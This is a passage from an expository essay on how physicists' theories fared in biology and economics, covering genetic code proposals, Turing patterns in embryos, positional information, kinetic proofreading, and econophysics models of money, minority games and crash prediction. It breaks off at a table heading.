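The three men were cautious about their result. They opened the note with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is subtler than argument, and ended by saying the idea might conceivably matter to biology but made "a nice problem" in any case. In the 1957 published version, which Roth quotes, they called their assumptions "too precarious for us to feel much confidence in" on theoretical grounds alone, and asked for experimental support.

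Many of their readers were less cautious. Roth writes that the code dominated thinking on the subject for several years. Delbrück, whose phage research had helped found the field, worked on the mathematics of such codes with Solomon Golomb. Hayes (2004) reports in *Ode to the Code* that Golomb later summed up the approach of the time as asking, "How would Nature have done it, if she were as clever as I?"

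### The first triplet read

Marshall Nirenberg, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health who did not belong to the club, wanted to find out whether RNA directs the making of proteins. He and Heinrich Matthaei, a plant physiologist from Germany, ground up *E. coli* and kept the parts of the cells that build proteins. They incubated this extract for 40 minutes with an enzyme that destroys DNA, until it had almost stopped making protein from the bacteria's own instructions. They could then add RNA of their choice and see what protein the extract made.

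According to Sharrer's *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, Matthaei added RNA made only of U to 20 tubes on 27 May 1961, each with a different radioactive amino acid. Only phenylalanine went into protein in quantity. *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961) reports that with radioactive phenylalanine, this RNA raised the protein's radioactivity from 44 to 39,800 counts a minute per milligram. RNA made only of A gave 50, and RNA made only of C gave 38.

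If the code consists of triplets, UUU means phenylalanine. UUU cannot mean anything in a comma-free code, so the first triplet decoded ruled out every code of that type. Crick (1963), in *On the Genetic Code*, thought it very unlikely that the result came from using an extract instead of living cells, because the reaction needed the same components as ordinary protein synthesis and the same inhibitors stopped it. By then another laboratory had also found that AAA probably means lysine.

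That second result could have come sooner. In *Deciphering the genetic code*, Nirenberg (2004) recalls that a visitor to Severo Ochoa's laboratory in New York had spent a year trying to make protein from RNA consisting only of A. The experiment had probably been working, but the standard method of collecting protein uses acid, which does not catch chains of lysine. Nirenberg presented his own result in Moscow in 1961 to about 35 people. Crick, whose theory the experiment refuted, then invited him to repeat the talk at a large symposium.

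### The frameshift experiments

Crick was meanwhile doing genetics experiments on T4, one of Delbrück's seven phages. T4 needs its rIIB gene to grow on one strain of *E. coli* but not on another, so even a very rare phage with a working gene is easy to detect. In *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* (1961), Crick, Barnett and colleagues used proflavin, a dye that causes bases to be added or lost. They called their first mutation "plus", then looked for second mutations in the same gene that cancelled it and called these "minus".

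They reasoned that the cell reads a gene in groups of fixed size from a fixed starting point, so an added base shifts all later groups. A sentence of three-letter words shows the effect. Each X is an added letter, and the third row is missing the R of RED.

| Change | Sentence read in threes | Does the gene work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | SHE HAD ONE RED HAT AND ONE BAG | Yes |
| One plus | SHE HXA DON ERE DHA TAN DON EBA G | No |
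| One plus, one minus | SHE HXA DON EED HAT AND ONE BAG | Yes |
| Two plus | SHE HXA DOX NER EDH ATA NDO NEB AG | No |
| Three plus | SHE HXA DOX NER XED HAT AND ONE BAG | Yes |

The mutations were in a part of the gene that tolerates wrong amino acids, so a short garbled stretch did little harm. Two plus mutations together left the gene inactive, but some sets of three restored it, as we would expect if the cell reads bases in groups of three. The plus-and-minus result was further evidence against the comma-free code. Between the two mutations, the cell reads triplets from the wrong starting point. In a comma-free code all of those triplets are meaningless, so the cell could not have completed the protein.

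The evidence for triplets was a little weaker than it looked. In 1987 Larry Gold and colleagues determined the base sequences of several of the mutants. Losick (2025) points out in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology* that FC1, a mutation Crick had classed as minus, was two added bases rather than one lost. Crick's group had combined it with two mutations that each remove a base, for a total change of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which would restore the reading whether codons had three, four or five bases.

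Losick shows that another of their combinations saves the conclusion. FC1 together with a mutation that adds one base also gave a working gene, for a total change of 2 + 1 = 3. Brenner called the argument a "house of cards", because nobody could accept one part of it without the rest. Biochemists soon confirmed the conclusion independently. Nirenberg's group made RNA from A and C in varying proportions, and the amount of the amino acid histidine in the resulting protein varied as expected if histidine's triplet has one A and two Cs.

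### The code that evolution produced

Between 1961 and 1966, biochemists worked out what the triplets mean. Of the 64 triplets, 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. Leucine has six triplets and methionine only one. Cells read the triplets from a fixed starting point, much like the solution that Crick, Griffith and Orgel had set aside.

The code limits the damage from errors, though it has no obvious mathematical pattern. Triplets that differ only in their last base often code for the same amino acid, and those with U in the middle all code for amino acids that repel water. Hayes recounts how David Haig and Laurence Hurst tested whether this is unusual. They kept the natural groups of triplets and shuffled the amino acids among them 10,000 times. Only two of the shuffled codes did better than the natural one at preserving affinity for water when a base changed, but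 56% did better at preserving electric charge. Hurst and Stephen Freeland then tried a million codes, allowing for some errors being more common than others, and only one beat the natural code on affinity for water.

Choosing the measure on which the genetic code does best makes the code look more exceptional than it is. Freeland, Hurst and colleagues therefore derived a new measure from the amino acid substitutions seen in real proteins. None of a million random codes beat the natural one, and they suggested that it might be the best possible. That suggestion is too strong, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle 20 amino acids, so even if only one in ten million is better, there are 240 billion better codes.

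Error tolerance does not explain how the code arose. Crick suggested that the code might be largely a historical accident, fixed because any later change would have altered every protein at once. Natural selection may have improved it before it became fixed. A theorist in 1957 could not have used either account to work out the codon table by counting.

### What the number twenty was worth

In 1955 Gamow and the microbiologist Martynas Yčas proposed another code that gives 20, like the diamond code and the comma-free code. Its triplets do not overlap, and the order of the bases within a triplet makes no difference. Four such triplets have all bases the same, 12 have two the same and four have all different, which makes 20. The three codes contradict one another, so at least two of the matches had to be coincidences. Getting 20 is also not very surprising, because a rule that puts the 64 triplets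 in groups of about three will give a number near 64/3, or about 21.

Stegmann lists 16 codes that theorists proposed between 1953 and 1958, all of them wrong. At least three gave exactly 20 amino acids, the real number. If wrong codes match that often, then as a rough estimate, a match multiplies the odds that a code is right by at most about five. Odds of 1 to 50 would rise to about 1 to 10. That is enough to make a code worth testing, which is all that Crick, Griffith and Orgel asked for.

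The frameshift argument was as abstract as the diamond and comma-free codes, but it was right and they were wrong. Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* treats the two codes as a warning to physicists against building biology on elegance, but a better distinction is whether the theorists knew the answer beforehand. Everyone who designed a code knew that it should specify about 20 amino acids. Crick's colleagues did not know what would happen when they put more than three plus mutations into one gene. As the theory predicted, four or five left the gene inactive and six restored it.

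## Pattern formation and the fly embryo, since 1952

The genetic code determines which protein a gene makes, but not where in the body cells make it. Three hours after a fruit fly's egg is laid, the embryo has about 6,000 cells that look much alike, but several genes are already active in seven regular stripes that help mark out the body's segments. Theorists had an explanation for such stripes long before anyone could see them. It was wrong about the fly, and biologists lost interest in it, but it has since fit the evidence better in mice.

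### Turing's mechanism

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, gave the explanation in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952). He asked how an almost uniform ball of cells can develop into an animal that is far from spherical, such as a horse. He worked as a physicist would, ignoring growth, electricity and the insides of cells, and called his model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification".

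Suppose a tissue contains two chemicals, an activator and an inhibitor. The activator increases production of both, and the inhibitor reduces production of both. In a well-stirred mixture, any extra activator soon produces enough inhibitor to cancel it. But if the inhibitor spreads through the tissue faster than the activator, some of it moves away before it can do so. Activator then keeps building up where it was already high, while the inhibitor that spread suppresses it nearby. A small random excess of activator becomes a peak with a trough on either side, and the next peak can form only beyond the trough.

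Turing's simplest example has two cells. The reactions make the activator at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and the inhibitor at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, where X and Y are their concentrations, so neither concentration changes when both equal 1. The first cell starts with 0.06 too much activator and 0.02 too much inhibitor, and the second with too little by the same amounts. In the first cell, the reactions add activator at a rate of 0.18 and inhibitor at 0.22. Diffusion removes activator at only 0.06 but inhibitor at 0.18, because the inhibitor diffuses nine times as fast. The net gains are 0.12 and 0.04, twice the original excesses, so the difference between the cells grows exponentially. In an isolated cell, the excess of activator would rise briefly to about 0.11 and then die away.

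For a continuous tissue, let x and y be small departures of the activator and inhibitor from their balanced values. x changes at the rate ax + by and y at the rate cx + dy, plus diffusion with constants Dx and Dy. Tyson (2026), in *Revisiting Turing's Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, derives the conditions, given here with x as the activator, for a pattern to grow from small disturbances.

| Condition | Meaning | Turing's two-cell numbers |
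|---|---|---|
| a + d < 0 | In a stirred mixture, the inhibitor's decay outweighs the activator's growth | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| ad − bc > 0 | The feedback through the inhibitor is strong enough to restore the balance | −35 + 36 = 1 |
| aDy + dDx > 2√(DxDy(ad − bc)) | The inhibitor spreads fast enough for bumps of some widths to grow | 19 is greater than 3 |

Since a is positive and d negative, the first and third conditions together require the inhibitor to diffuse faster than the activator. With Turing's reaction rates, it would have to diffuse about twice as fast. Turing's simulation of a ring of 20 cells used different reactions. Tyson found that this system is at the edge of instability, so its three stripes grow only from a large disturbance.

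The distance between peaks depends on the reaction and diffusion rates and hardly on the size of the tissue. A larger embryo should therefore have more stripes, not wider ones. Turing thought this might explain why woodruff, a woodland plant, has from five to nine leaves in a whorl. He also saw that it did not fit flowers, in which five petals are very common and seven are rare.

Few biologists took notice. Krause, Painter and Headon (2026), in *Beyond the Blueprint*, quote the embryologist Conrad Waddington, who in 1956 thought the process might account for mottled markings in "relatively unimportant spaces". In 1972 Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt, who had both trained as physicists, arrived at the idea independently and described it in terms of activators and inhibitors. Chemists did not produce a Turing pattern in the laboratory until 1990, and they succeeded partly by luck, because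 the starch they had added to make the reaction visible also bound iodide and slowed its diffusion.

### Seven stripes, made separately

The fly looked like an ideal case for Turing's theory. In 1978 Stuart Kauffman and colleagues proposed that chemical waves of this kind divide the embryo into segments. Two years later Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus reported finding "pair-rule" genes in a large search for mutants. A fly without a working copy of one of these genes loses a strip from every second segment, as one might expect if the gene helped make a wave.

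Geneticists then found mutations that affected just one stripe, as Pacific Standard's *Eye on the Fly* recounts. This could not happen if a single wave formed all the stripes.

The stripes form in steps. The mother leaves RNA for a protein called Bicoid at the head end of the egg, and the protein spreads from there, so its concentration falls towards the tail. Bicoid and other maternal signals switch on the "gap" genes, each in one or two broad bands. The gap proteins then control the pair-rule genes. One of these, *even-skipped*, is active in seven stripes and has five control regions, stretches of DNA where proteins bind and switch the gene on or off. Stripes 1, 2 and 5 each have their own region, stripes 3 and 7 share one, and stripes 4 and 6 share another. When biologists attached the stripe 2 region to a bacterial gene and put the combined DNA into flies, the bacterial gene was active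 only in stripe 2.

In the standard account of *even-skipped* stripe 2, Bicoid and the gap protein Hunchback allow the gene to be active over a broad area. Two other gap proteins, Giant and Krüppel, shut it off in front of the stripe and behind it. *Cellular resolution models for even skipped regulation in the entire Drosophila embryo* reproduces the stripe cell by cell from the measured concentrations of these four proteins. However, Vincent, Staller and colleagues (2018), in *Hunchback is counter-repressed to regulate even-skipped stripe 2 expression in Drosophila embryos*, found that Hunchback would repress the gene here if nearby DNA did not prevent it. Like *even-skipped*, three other pair-rule genes build most of their pattern stripe by stripe, according to *How to make stripes*.

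Biologists remember the word "inelegantly" from the title of Akam's *Making stripes inelegantly* (1989). Turing's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a nearly uniform starting state, and a fly's egg has a head end before development begins. He had noted this limit himself, writing that most of an organism, most of the time, develops from one pattern into another. A mechanism that spaces stripes at a fixed distance would also have had trouble producing exactly seven in embryos of different lengths.

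Akam recalls Nüsslein-Volhard complaining that Meinhardt's models had misled her field for years. Meinhardt did not accept that theorists had got the fly wrong. His page for the Max Planck Institute for Biology lists papers from 1985 and 1986 in which he had already proposed a hierarchy, with each pattern inducing the next. But by then the first results on single stripes were coming in, and the theory's distinctive prediction had been the waves.

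### What counts as an explanation

Evelyn Fox Keller, who trained as a theoretical physicist, had lost a similar argument. In 1970 she and the mathematician Lee Segel showed how scattered slime mould cells could gather into a mass without a leader if each moved towards a chemical that they all release. She later wrote that biologists kept looking for special "pacemaker" cells.

Keller argues in *Making Sense of Life* (2002) that each scientific community has its own "epistemological culture", a set of norms for what counts as understanding something. Physicists tend to want a simple model from which the phenomenon follows, even if no real system matches it exactly, and a list of five control regions is only a description by that standard. Biologists who study embryos tend to want to identify the actual parts and see evidence that removing one of them removes the effect, so equations for two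 unnamed chemicals explain very little by their standard.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reviewed Keller's book in The New York Review of Books and thought that this left out an earlier question, what a theory is supposed to do. Some theories are tools for calculating with mechanisms that are already known, such as the mathematics of how gene frequencies change in a population. Others, including Turing's, offer a framework for mechanisms nobody has found yet. Lewontin also discussed Keller's example of a model of five fly segmentation genes, with 136 equations and about 50 unmeasured parameters. No reasonable choice of parameters gave the right pattern, and Keller thought the model would have been too opaque to aid understanding even if it had worked. But in 2000 the modellers, George von Dassow and colleagues, added two interactions, and about one in 200 random choices of parameters then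 worked. This suggested that the pattern of interactions mattered more than the exact parameter values.

In American Scientist, David Hull wanted Keller to look beyond embryology to physics and chemistry, where he expected even more variety in methods and aims. She had suggested that embryos may be too complex for people to understand. Hull found that plausible, but pointed out that researchers have to assume they can understand whatever they study.

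Keller's account helps explain why biologists ignored Turing for so long. It explains less about the fly, because the mutants that lost one stripe were evidence against a single wave by either standard. Lewontin went on to write that developmental genetics owed nothing to Turing's model, which was fair in 2003 but out of date a decade later.

### Ridges and digits

The roof of a mouse's mouth has eight ridges that run from side to side. Before each ridge forms, a stripe of cells switches on the gene for a signalling protein, Sonic hedgehog (Shh). New stripes appear where growth has opened a gap of more than about 0.2 millimetres. A simpler theory than Turing's could explain this pattern. If every stripe gives off an inhibitor that fades with distance, a new stripe can form wherever the inhibitor is weak enough.

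In 2012 Economou, Ohazama and colleagues, in *Periodic stripe formation by a Turing-mechanism operating at growth zones*, found a way to tell the two theories apart. They removed the second ridge from embryonic palates and kept the rest alive in a dish. Under the simpler theory, a new stripe should form near the cut edge, where the inhibitor is gone, and none should touch an existing stripe. Instead, after 48 hours, new stripes had branched off the third ridge and grown towards the cut, as they do in simulations of Turing's equations. Drugs helped identify the activator and inhibitor. Blocking a family of signals called FGF weakened the stripes, so FGF looked like the activator. Blocking Shh broadened the stripes within a day, and a drug that mimics Shh narrowed them, as expected if Shh were the inhibitor.

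In *Perturbation analysis of a multi-morphogen Turing reaction-diffusion stripe patterning system* (2020), Economou, Monk and Green blocked four signalling pathways in turn and found that each affected the width or strength of the stripes, but none changed their spacing. No classic two-chemical model fitted the results. They then searched the larger networks that can produce a Turing pattern, about four million by their count, and found that 154 of the simplest were still consistent with the data. The experiments therefore support a Turing mechanism much more firmly than any particular version of it.

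Fingers and toes also begin as stripes. In 2012 Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues removed more and more copies of certain Hox genes from mice that already had extra digits. The paws grew still more digits, thinner and closer together. This is expected if the genes set the wavelength of a Turing pattern, and hard to explain if each digit has its own instructions. In *Digit patterning is controlled by a Bmp-Sox9-Wnt Turing network* (2014), Raspopovic, Marcon and colleagues proposed which molecules are involved. Their model also needs gradients across the limb, so it combines Turing's idea with the kind of prior signal that organises the fly embryo.

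*The fin-to-limb transition as the re-organization of a Turing pattern* reports the same interactions in catshark fins, where the skeleton starts as spots. Zebrafish seem not to use these interactions. In 2025, *WNT signaling coordinately controls mouse limb bud outgrowth* extended the digit network to six components. The extended network still produces patterns in simulation, but some of its links are hypothetical.

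Krause and colleagues count the palate, digits, hair, feathers and fingerprints as encouraging cases, but they do not think anyone has a complete case. Biologists can rarely measure how fast a signal diffuses in living tissue. More seriously, a modeller can adjust even a simple Turing model to match almost any pattern and the results of many experiments that disturb it. Siero and Deinum (2025), in *The Turing heritage for plant biology*, therefore recommend predicting how a pattern develops as well as its final form. The branching stripes in the palate are good evidence because they are incompatible with the rival theory.

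### Position, measured in bits

In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed "positional information", the idea that a cell's fate depends on a signal whose level varies with position, as Bicoid's does. He did not quantify the information. In *Positional information, in bits* (2013), the physicists Julien Dubuis, Gašper Tkačik, Thomas Gregor and William Bialek measured it in the fly with Wieschaus, whose mutants had helped to start the subject.

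A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A gene that was on in half the embryo and off in the rest would supply one bit about a cell's position. The team stained embryos for four gap proteins and recorded how much each protein's level at the same place varied from embryo to embryo. Single genes carried nearly two bits, so their intermediate levels matter as well as the boundaries between on and off. The four levels together were enough to locate a cell to within about 1% of the embryo's length, roughly the width of one cell.

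We can convert that error into bits. If positions are equally likely along a length L and the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the information is about log₂(L/(σ√(2πe))). For the middle 80% of the embryo and an error of 1%, this gives log₂(80/4.13), or 4.3 bits, which is close to what the team measured and enough to tell about 19 zones apart without mistakes. Neighbouring cells can still occasionally be confused, so the team was about right to say that each cell has "nearly" a unique identity.

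These numbers describe normal embryos, and a theory can fit the data it came from without being true. Mariela Petkova and four colleagues, again including Wieschaus, set a harder test in *Optimal decoding of cellular identities in a genetic network* (2019). Using only normal embryos, they applied Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each position given the levels of the four gap proteins. They then used this calculation to predict the stripes of pair-rule genes in mutants that lacked some of the mother's signals, where the gap proteins are badly displaced. If a mutant cell had the protein levels normally found at the third stripe, for example, they predicted a stripe at that cell, wherever it was in the embryo. They had no adjustable parameters left, and the stripes appeared where they had predicted.

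The calculation does not involve control regions, so it cannot replace the geneticists' account of how the DNA responds to the proteins. It does show that this untidy machinery makes close to the best possible use of four noisy signals. In 2025 Thomas Sokolowski and colleagues tuned a model of the gap genes, with more than 50 parameters, to carry as much information about position as a limited number of molecules allows. They never fitted it to the fly's pattern, but the best networks were much like the real one.

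### The price of accuracy

John Hopfield, a physicist now better known for a network model of memory, had reasoned from a physical limit much earlier, in 1974. He asked how cells make so few mistakes when they build proteins. The amino acids isoleucine and valine differ by one small group of atoms, so an enzyme that attaches isoleucine to its transfer RNA will sometimes pick up valine. If the right molecule binds more strongly by an energy ΔE, then at equilibrium the ratio of wrong to right can be no lower than e^(−ΔE/kT), where kT is the energy of heat motion. For ΔE = 4.6kT, that is one mistake in 100, but cells make far fewer mistakes than such estimates allow.

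Hopfield proposed that the enzyme checks each molecule twice, with a step between the checks that uses fuel and so is practically irreversible. A wrong molecule has to get past both checks, so the error rate falls to 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. Without the fuel, the second check would only settle to the same equilibrium as the first. Hopfield called this kinetic proofreading. Jacques Ninio independently published much the same idea in 1975.

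The idea implied that the enzyme should use far more fuel for each mistake that gets through than for each correct product, since it rejects most wrong molecules only after using fuel on them. In 1976 Hopfield and three colleagues measured how much ATP, the cell's main fuel, the enzyme used. It used about 1.5 molecules for each isoleucine it attached correctly and about 270 for each valine it attached by mistake. Alan Fersht and others later showed that this enzyme has a separate site for removing valine, which Hopfield's simplest scheme did not include. The ribosome, which assembles the protein, follows the scheme more closely. It checks each transfer RNA against its triplet once before splitting a molecule of another fuel, GTP, and once afterwards.

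## Physicists in economics and their critics, 1995 to 2016

Hopfield could calculate how much energy accuracy requires because a cell cannot create energy and must use fuel for every check. When physicists moved into economics in the 1990s, some of them also looked for a conserved quantity there and chose money. Others used the mathematics of magnets to model competing traders, or treated a market crash as a critical point. In 2006 four economists who liked much of this work published a list of its faults.

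### Why markets attracted physicists

According to the timeline in *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020), the Indian physicists M. N. Saha and B. N. Srivastava suggested in a 1931 textbook on heat that statistical physics might explain the distribution of incomes. Bouchaud (2019), in *Econophysics*, mentions a more usual starting date for econophysics, a 1987 conference in Santa Fe that the physicists Philip Anderson and David Pines organised with the economist Kenneth Arrow. When the economists there described theories in which people form rational expectations and markets are efficient, Anderson asked, "Do you guys really believe that?" The physicist Eugene Stanley coined the word "econophysics" at a conference in Kolkata in 1995.

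Physicists found in markets a huge supply of precise data, which is rare in the study of society. Lux (2008), in *Applications of Statistical Physics in Finance and Economics*, writes that these data and the power laws in them motivated most of the field. Some of the field's descriptive work has lasted.

Physicists could also find jobs in finance, as banks had been hiring them since the 1980s. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who trained as a statistical physicist, suspects that fashion mattered more. Shalizi's *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007) counts abstracts containing the word "market" on the physicists' main preprint server. The number rose from 25 in 1998 to 108 in 2001, around the peak of the internet stock bubble, and was down to 79 in 2004. But it reached a new high of 124 in 2006, and he admits that he made no systematic study.

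### Random exchange of money

In *Statistical mechanics of money*, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000) imagined a closed economy in which people meet in random pairs. In each pair, one person is chosen at random to pay the other, and does so only if they can afford it. These payments conserve the total amount of money, just as collisions between gas atoms conserve their total energy.

For example, three people can share three coins in ten ways. If one coin moves at a time, every move is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run all ten arrangements are equally common. Any one person has no coins in four of the arrangements, one coin in three, two coins in two and all three coins in one. Having nothing is the most likely state because it leaves the most ways for the other two people to share the coins.

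Now let N people share M coins. If one person has m coins, the number of ways to share the rest is (M − m + N − 2)! / [(M − m)!(N − 2)!]. Giving that person one more coin multiplies this number by (M − m)/(M − m + N − 2). In a large population, this factor is close to M/(M + N) for any m much smaller than M. Each extra coin therefore multiplies the probability of a holding by about the same factor, which gives an exponential distribution. When the average holding T = M/N is much larger than one coin, the distribution is P(m) = (1/T)e^(−m/T). Physicists know this as the Boltzmann–Gibbs law for the energies of atoms, where T is the temperature.

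In this distribution, 63% of people have less than the average, and the richest fifth hold 52% of the money, even though nobody is more skilled than anyone else. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko got the same curve in simulations with several rules for payment size, and when they added firms that borrow, hire and sell. Allowing debt widens the spread. If the average holding is 1,000 and people may owe up to 800, T rises to 1,800.

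The result depends on moves being reversible, which they are not if the loser pays a third of whatever he has. Someone with 90 who loses to someone with 30 pays 30, leaving both with 60. If the winner then loses the next round, she pays 20, and they have 80 and 40 instead of the original 90 and 30. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko found that this rule gives a different distribution, with very few people close to zero.

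They also warned that money is only part of wealth, because people can make and destroy goods. Income can grow even when the amount of money is fixed. If a diner pays a cook $20 and the cook passes the same note to a plumber, $20 of money has produced $40 of income. If the cook and the plumber also learn to work faster, there are more meals and repairs for everyone. The exponential distribution was derived by assuming a fixed total, so that an extra coin for one person leaves fewer ways to divide the rest among everyone else. That derivation no longer applies in an economy that produces and grows, because one person's gain need not reduce what is available to the others. Gallegati, Keen and colleagues (2006) made this their main objection in *Worrying trends in econophysics*, though they allowed that conservation might be a reasonable approximation for hunter-gatherers.

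It is doubtful that even money is conserved, because banks create it when they lend. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko counted each debt as negative money, so that a loan leaves the total unchanged. Economists' measures of money leave out the debts, which made it hard to find data to test the theory. Yakovenko later argued, in *Statistical mechanics approach to the probability distribution of money* (2010), that the distribution still holds if central banks create money slowly compared with the rate at which trade spreads it. The physicist Joseph McCauley, in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, objected that credit creates and destroys money rapidly. He added that conservation laws come from symmetries, as the conservation of the pendulum's energy does. He had found only one symmetry in finance, the absence of riskless profits, and saw no reason to expect conservation laws in trading.

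The exponential nevertheless fits some data well. In US tax records from 1983 to 2001, it describes all but the top 1–3% of incomes, which follow a power law. But the derivation requires a conserved quantity, and income is not conserved, so the fit does not confirm the derivation. Other models also give similar curves, just as several wrong genetic codes gave 20 amino acids. Lux describes one in which people trade two goods voluntarily as their tastes change. He thinks the physicists' models show that chance alone could produce most of the distribution. He also relays the complaint that these models describe an economy of theft and fraud, since anyone who disliked risk would refuse to take part.

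The sociologist John Angle had published almost the same model in 1986, but the physicists overlooked it. Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, writes that exchange models lack empirical validation and that their rules have been somewhat arbitrary. He adds that the exponential distribution has a Gini index (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of 0.5, well below that of wealth in real economies. Physicists had an alternative from the start. In 2000 Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Mézard let each person's wealth also grow or shrink at a random rate, as investments do, and obtained a power law for the largest fortunes.

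### The minority game

The economist Brian Arthur posed a puzzle about a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. In Shalizi's version, 100 people like to go there, but the evening is unpleasant if more than 40 turn up, and each person must decide without knowing the others' decisions. No shared forecast can be right, because everyone will come if they all expect a quiet night and stay away if they all expect a crowd.

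The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game. In each round, an odd number of players choose 0 or 1, and those on the less popular side win. Players remember which side won each of the last m rounds and choose using a table that gives a choice for every possible history. If m is 3, there are 2³ = 8 histories and so 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. In the usual version, each player receives a few tables at random and uses the one that would have done best so far.

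These simple players can coordinate to split more evenly than they would by chance. If 101 players tossed coins, the number choosing 1 would typically be about five away from an even split. Players with very short memories do worse, because many of them switch to the same choice at once. Players with two tables each and a memory of m rounds split most evenly when 2^m is about a third of the number of players, which for 101 players means a memory of five rounds. Physicists calculated that this point is a phase transition in a very large population.

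They could do so because each player's tables are random but fixed, like the forces between atoms in a spin glass. Spin glasses are disordered magnets that statistical physicists had studied for decades. Shalizi thinks much of the game's appeal was that they already knew the mathematics. He considers some of the work clever, but not the claims that it applies to financial markets and traffic.

His main objection is that psychologists and experimental economists had already studied how people choose in competitive situations, and their results look nothing like a choice among look-up tables. In experiments that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in 1988, players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. The number who entered was close to the number the theory predicted, although the players could not communicate and did not reason as the theory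 supposes. A model that produces a realistic total is therefore only weakly supported as a description of how people decide.

Shalizi knew of no proof that realistic players belong to the same universality class as players who use tables. A physicist would need such a proof to argue from universality that the details of individual choice do not matter, and the argument would apply only near the critical point. McCauley was friendlier to the game's inventors but wrote that the game does not describe trading in real markets quantitatively.

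### Crashes as critical points

Didier Sornette, Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit used the Ising model more directly. Their traders are either optimists or pessimists and tend to copy their neighbours, much as the arrows in that model of a magnet tend to line up with theirs. When imitation is weak, opinions stay mixed. As it strengthens towards a critical point, larger and larger groups agree, and at or near that point a small disturbance can make everyone sell at once, causing a crash.

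They linked imitation to prices by assuming that traders are rational about risk. Traders will hold a stock at risk of crashing only if its price is rising fast enough to compensate them, so the growth rate of the price equals κh, where h is the chance of a crash per unit of time and κ is the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. If h increases as (t_c − t)^(β−1) as the critical time t_c approaches, adding up the growth gives ln P = A + B(t_c − t)^β. With B negative and β between 0 and 1, the price climbs more and more steeply.

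On an ordinary grid of traders there is nothing more to the formula. A special hierarchical network, which the model simply assumes, adds oscillations:

ln P = A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ]

Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left, each swing lasts e^(−2π/ω) times as long as the one before. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) gives 6.36 as the typical value of ω, so a 100-day swing would be followed by swings of 37 and 14 days. An analyst fits the seven unknown numbers to past prices and takes the fitted t_c as the most probable date for the end of the bubble.

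Physicists were among the first to object. In 1998 Laloux, Potters and colleagues argued in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* that a seven-parameter fit to noisy data was dubious. One of them, Bouchaud, had co-written an early paper on the idea with Sornette and Johansen. Supporters had publicised a winning bet on the market fall of October 1997, but Laloux and colleagues disclosed an earlier one. In May 1995 one of them had spent $1 million on options that would pay off if Japanese government bonds crashed at the end of the month, as Sornette had privately predicted. The bonds did not crash, and only careful trading avoided a loss.

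They also checked the 1997 pattern. Successive low points in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had come 403, 182 and 97 days apart. Each gap was about half the one before, which implied another low after about 48 days, and it came after 44. The pattern also implied a further low about 20 days later, but none occurred.

In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001), Sornette and Johansen answered their critics with 20 major cases and tests on two decades of Hong Kong prices, though they said the problem was "still in its infancy". *Testing for financial crashes* later examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had values of the model parameters β and ω within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified after looking at earlier crashes.

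Forecasts are a fairer test, because nobody can fit a model to future prices. In August 2002 Sornette forecast on his website that the S&P 500 would drop below 700 by mid-2004. In mid-2004 the index was above 1,100, LeCompte recounts in *When Stock Market Models Crash*. That December Sornette acknowledged that his predictions "have not been verified". He explained that the model included only imitation among investors and left out the economy and the US central bank.

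### Forecasts registered in advance

Sornette's group then designed a stricter test. From November 2009 they wrote forecasts and kept them secret, but published a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Six months later they released the documents, including the forecasts that had failed.

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, began with forecasts for four assets. They counted Brazil's share index and gold as successes. A bond index had already slowed before the forecast, and cotton fell by 12% but then recovered. They had not defined success in advance, and conceded that it would have been better to do so. The lack of a definition affected the result for Brazil, which they counted as a success because the index stopped growing within the forecast window, although its largest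 fall, of 11%, came about two weeks after the window closed.

The set registered in November 2010 was larger. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* and gave likely end dates for 25 of them. They later scored themselves −1, 0 or 1 on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". They gave 24 of the 27 assets a 1 for whether there had been a bubble, and none a −1. They gave at least 15 of the 25 end dates a 1 and at least three a −1.

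However, these forecasts were far from independent. The group noted that at least 21 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data. Most of the successes therefore reflect a single fall across world markets. The forecast windows also made success easy. Each asset had a wide window meant to contain the end date with 90% probability, and 23 of the 25 wide windows had opened by 10 November, so a general fall that week would have landed inside nearly all of them. To show skill, the group would have needed to compare its score with that of randomly chosen assets and dates.

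McCauley thought the model could not be refuted because it has too many free parameters. That is a fair criticism of fits to past crashes, but the 2002 forecast was specific enough to fail. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues still defended the model in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (2011), writing that analysts had applied it successfully.

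### The dispute of 2006

Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod were unusually sympathetic critics of econophysics. They thought little of orthodox economics and had previously published in *Physica A*, the physics journal where much of the research in econophysics appeared, as did their critique. They credited econophysicists with important findings about finance and the sizes of firms, where data are plentiful. They were concerned about econophysicists' theories and their move into areas with poorer data. McCauley, who had made some of the same criticisms, accepted half of their points.

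| Complaint | Example | McCauley's reply |
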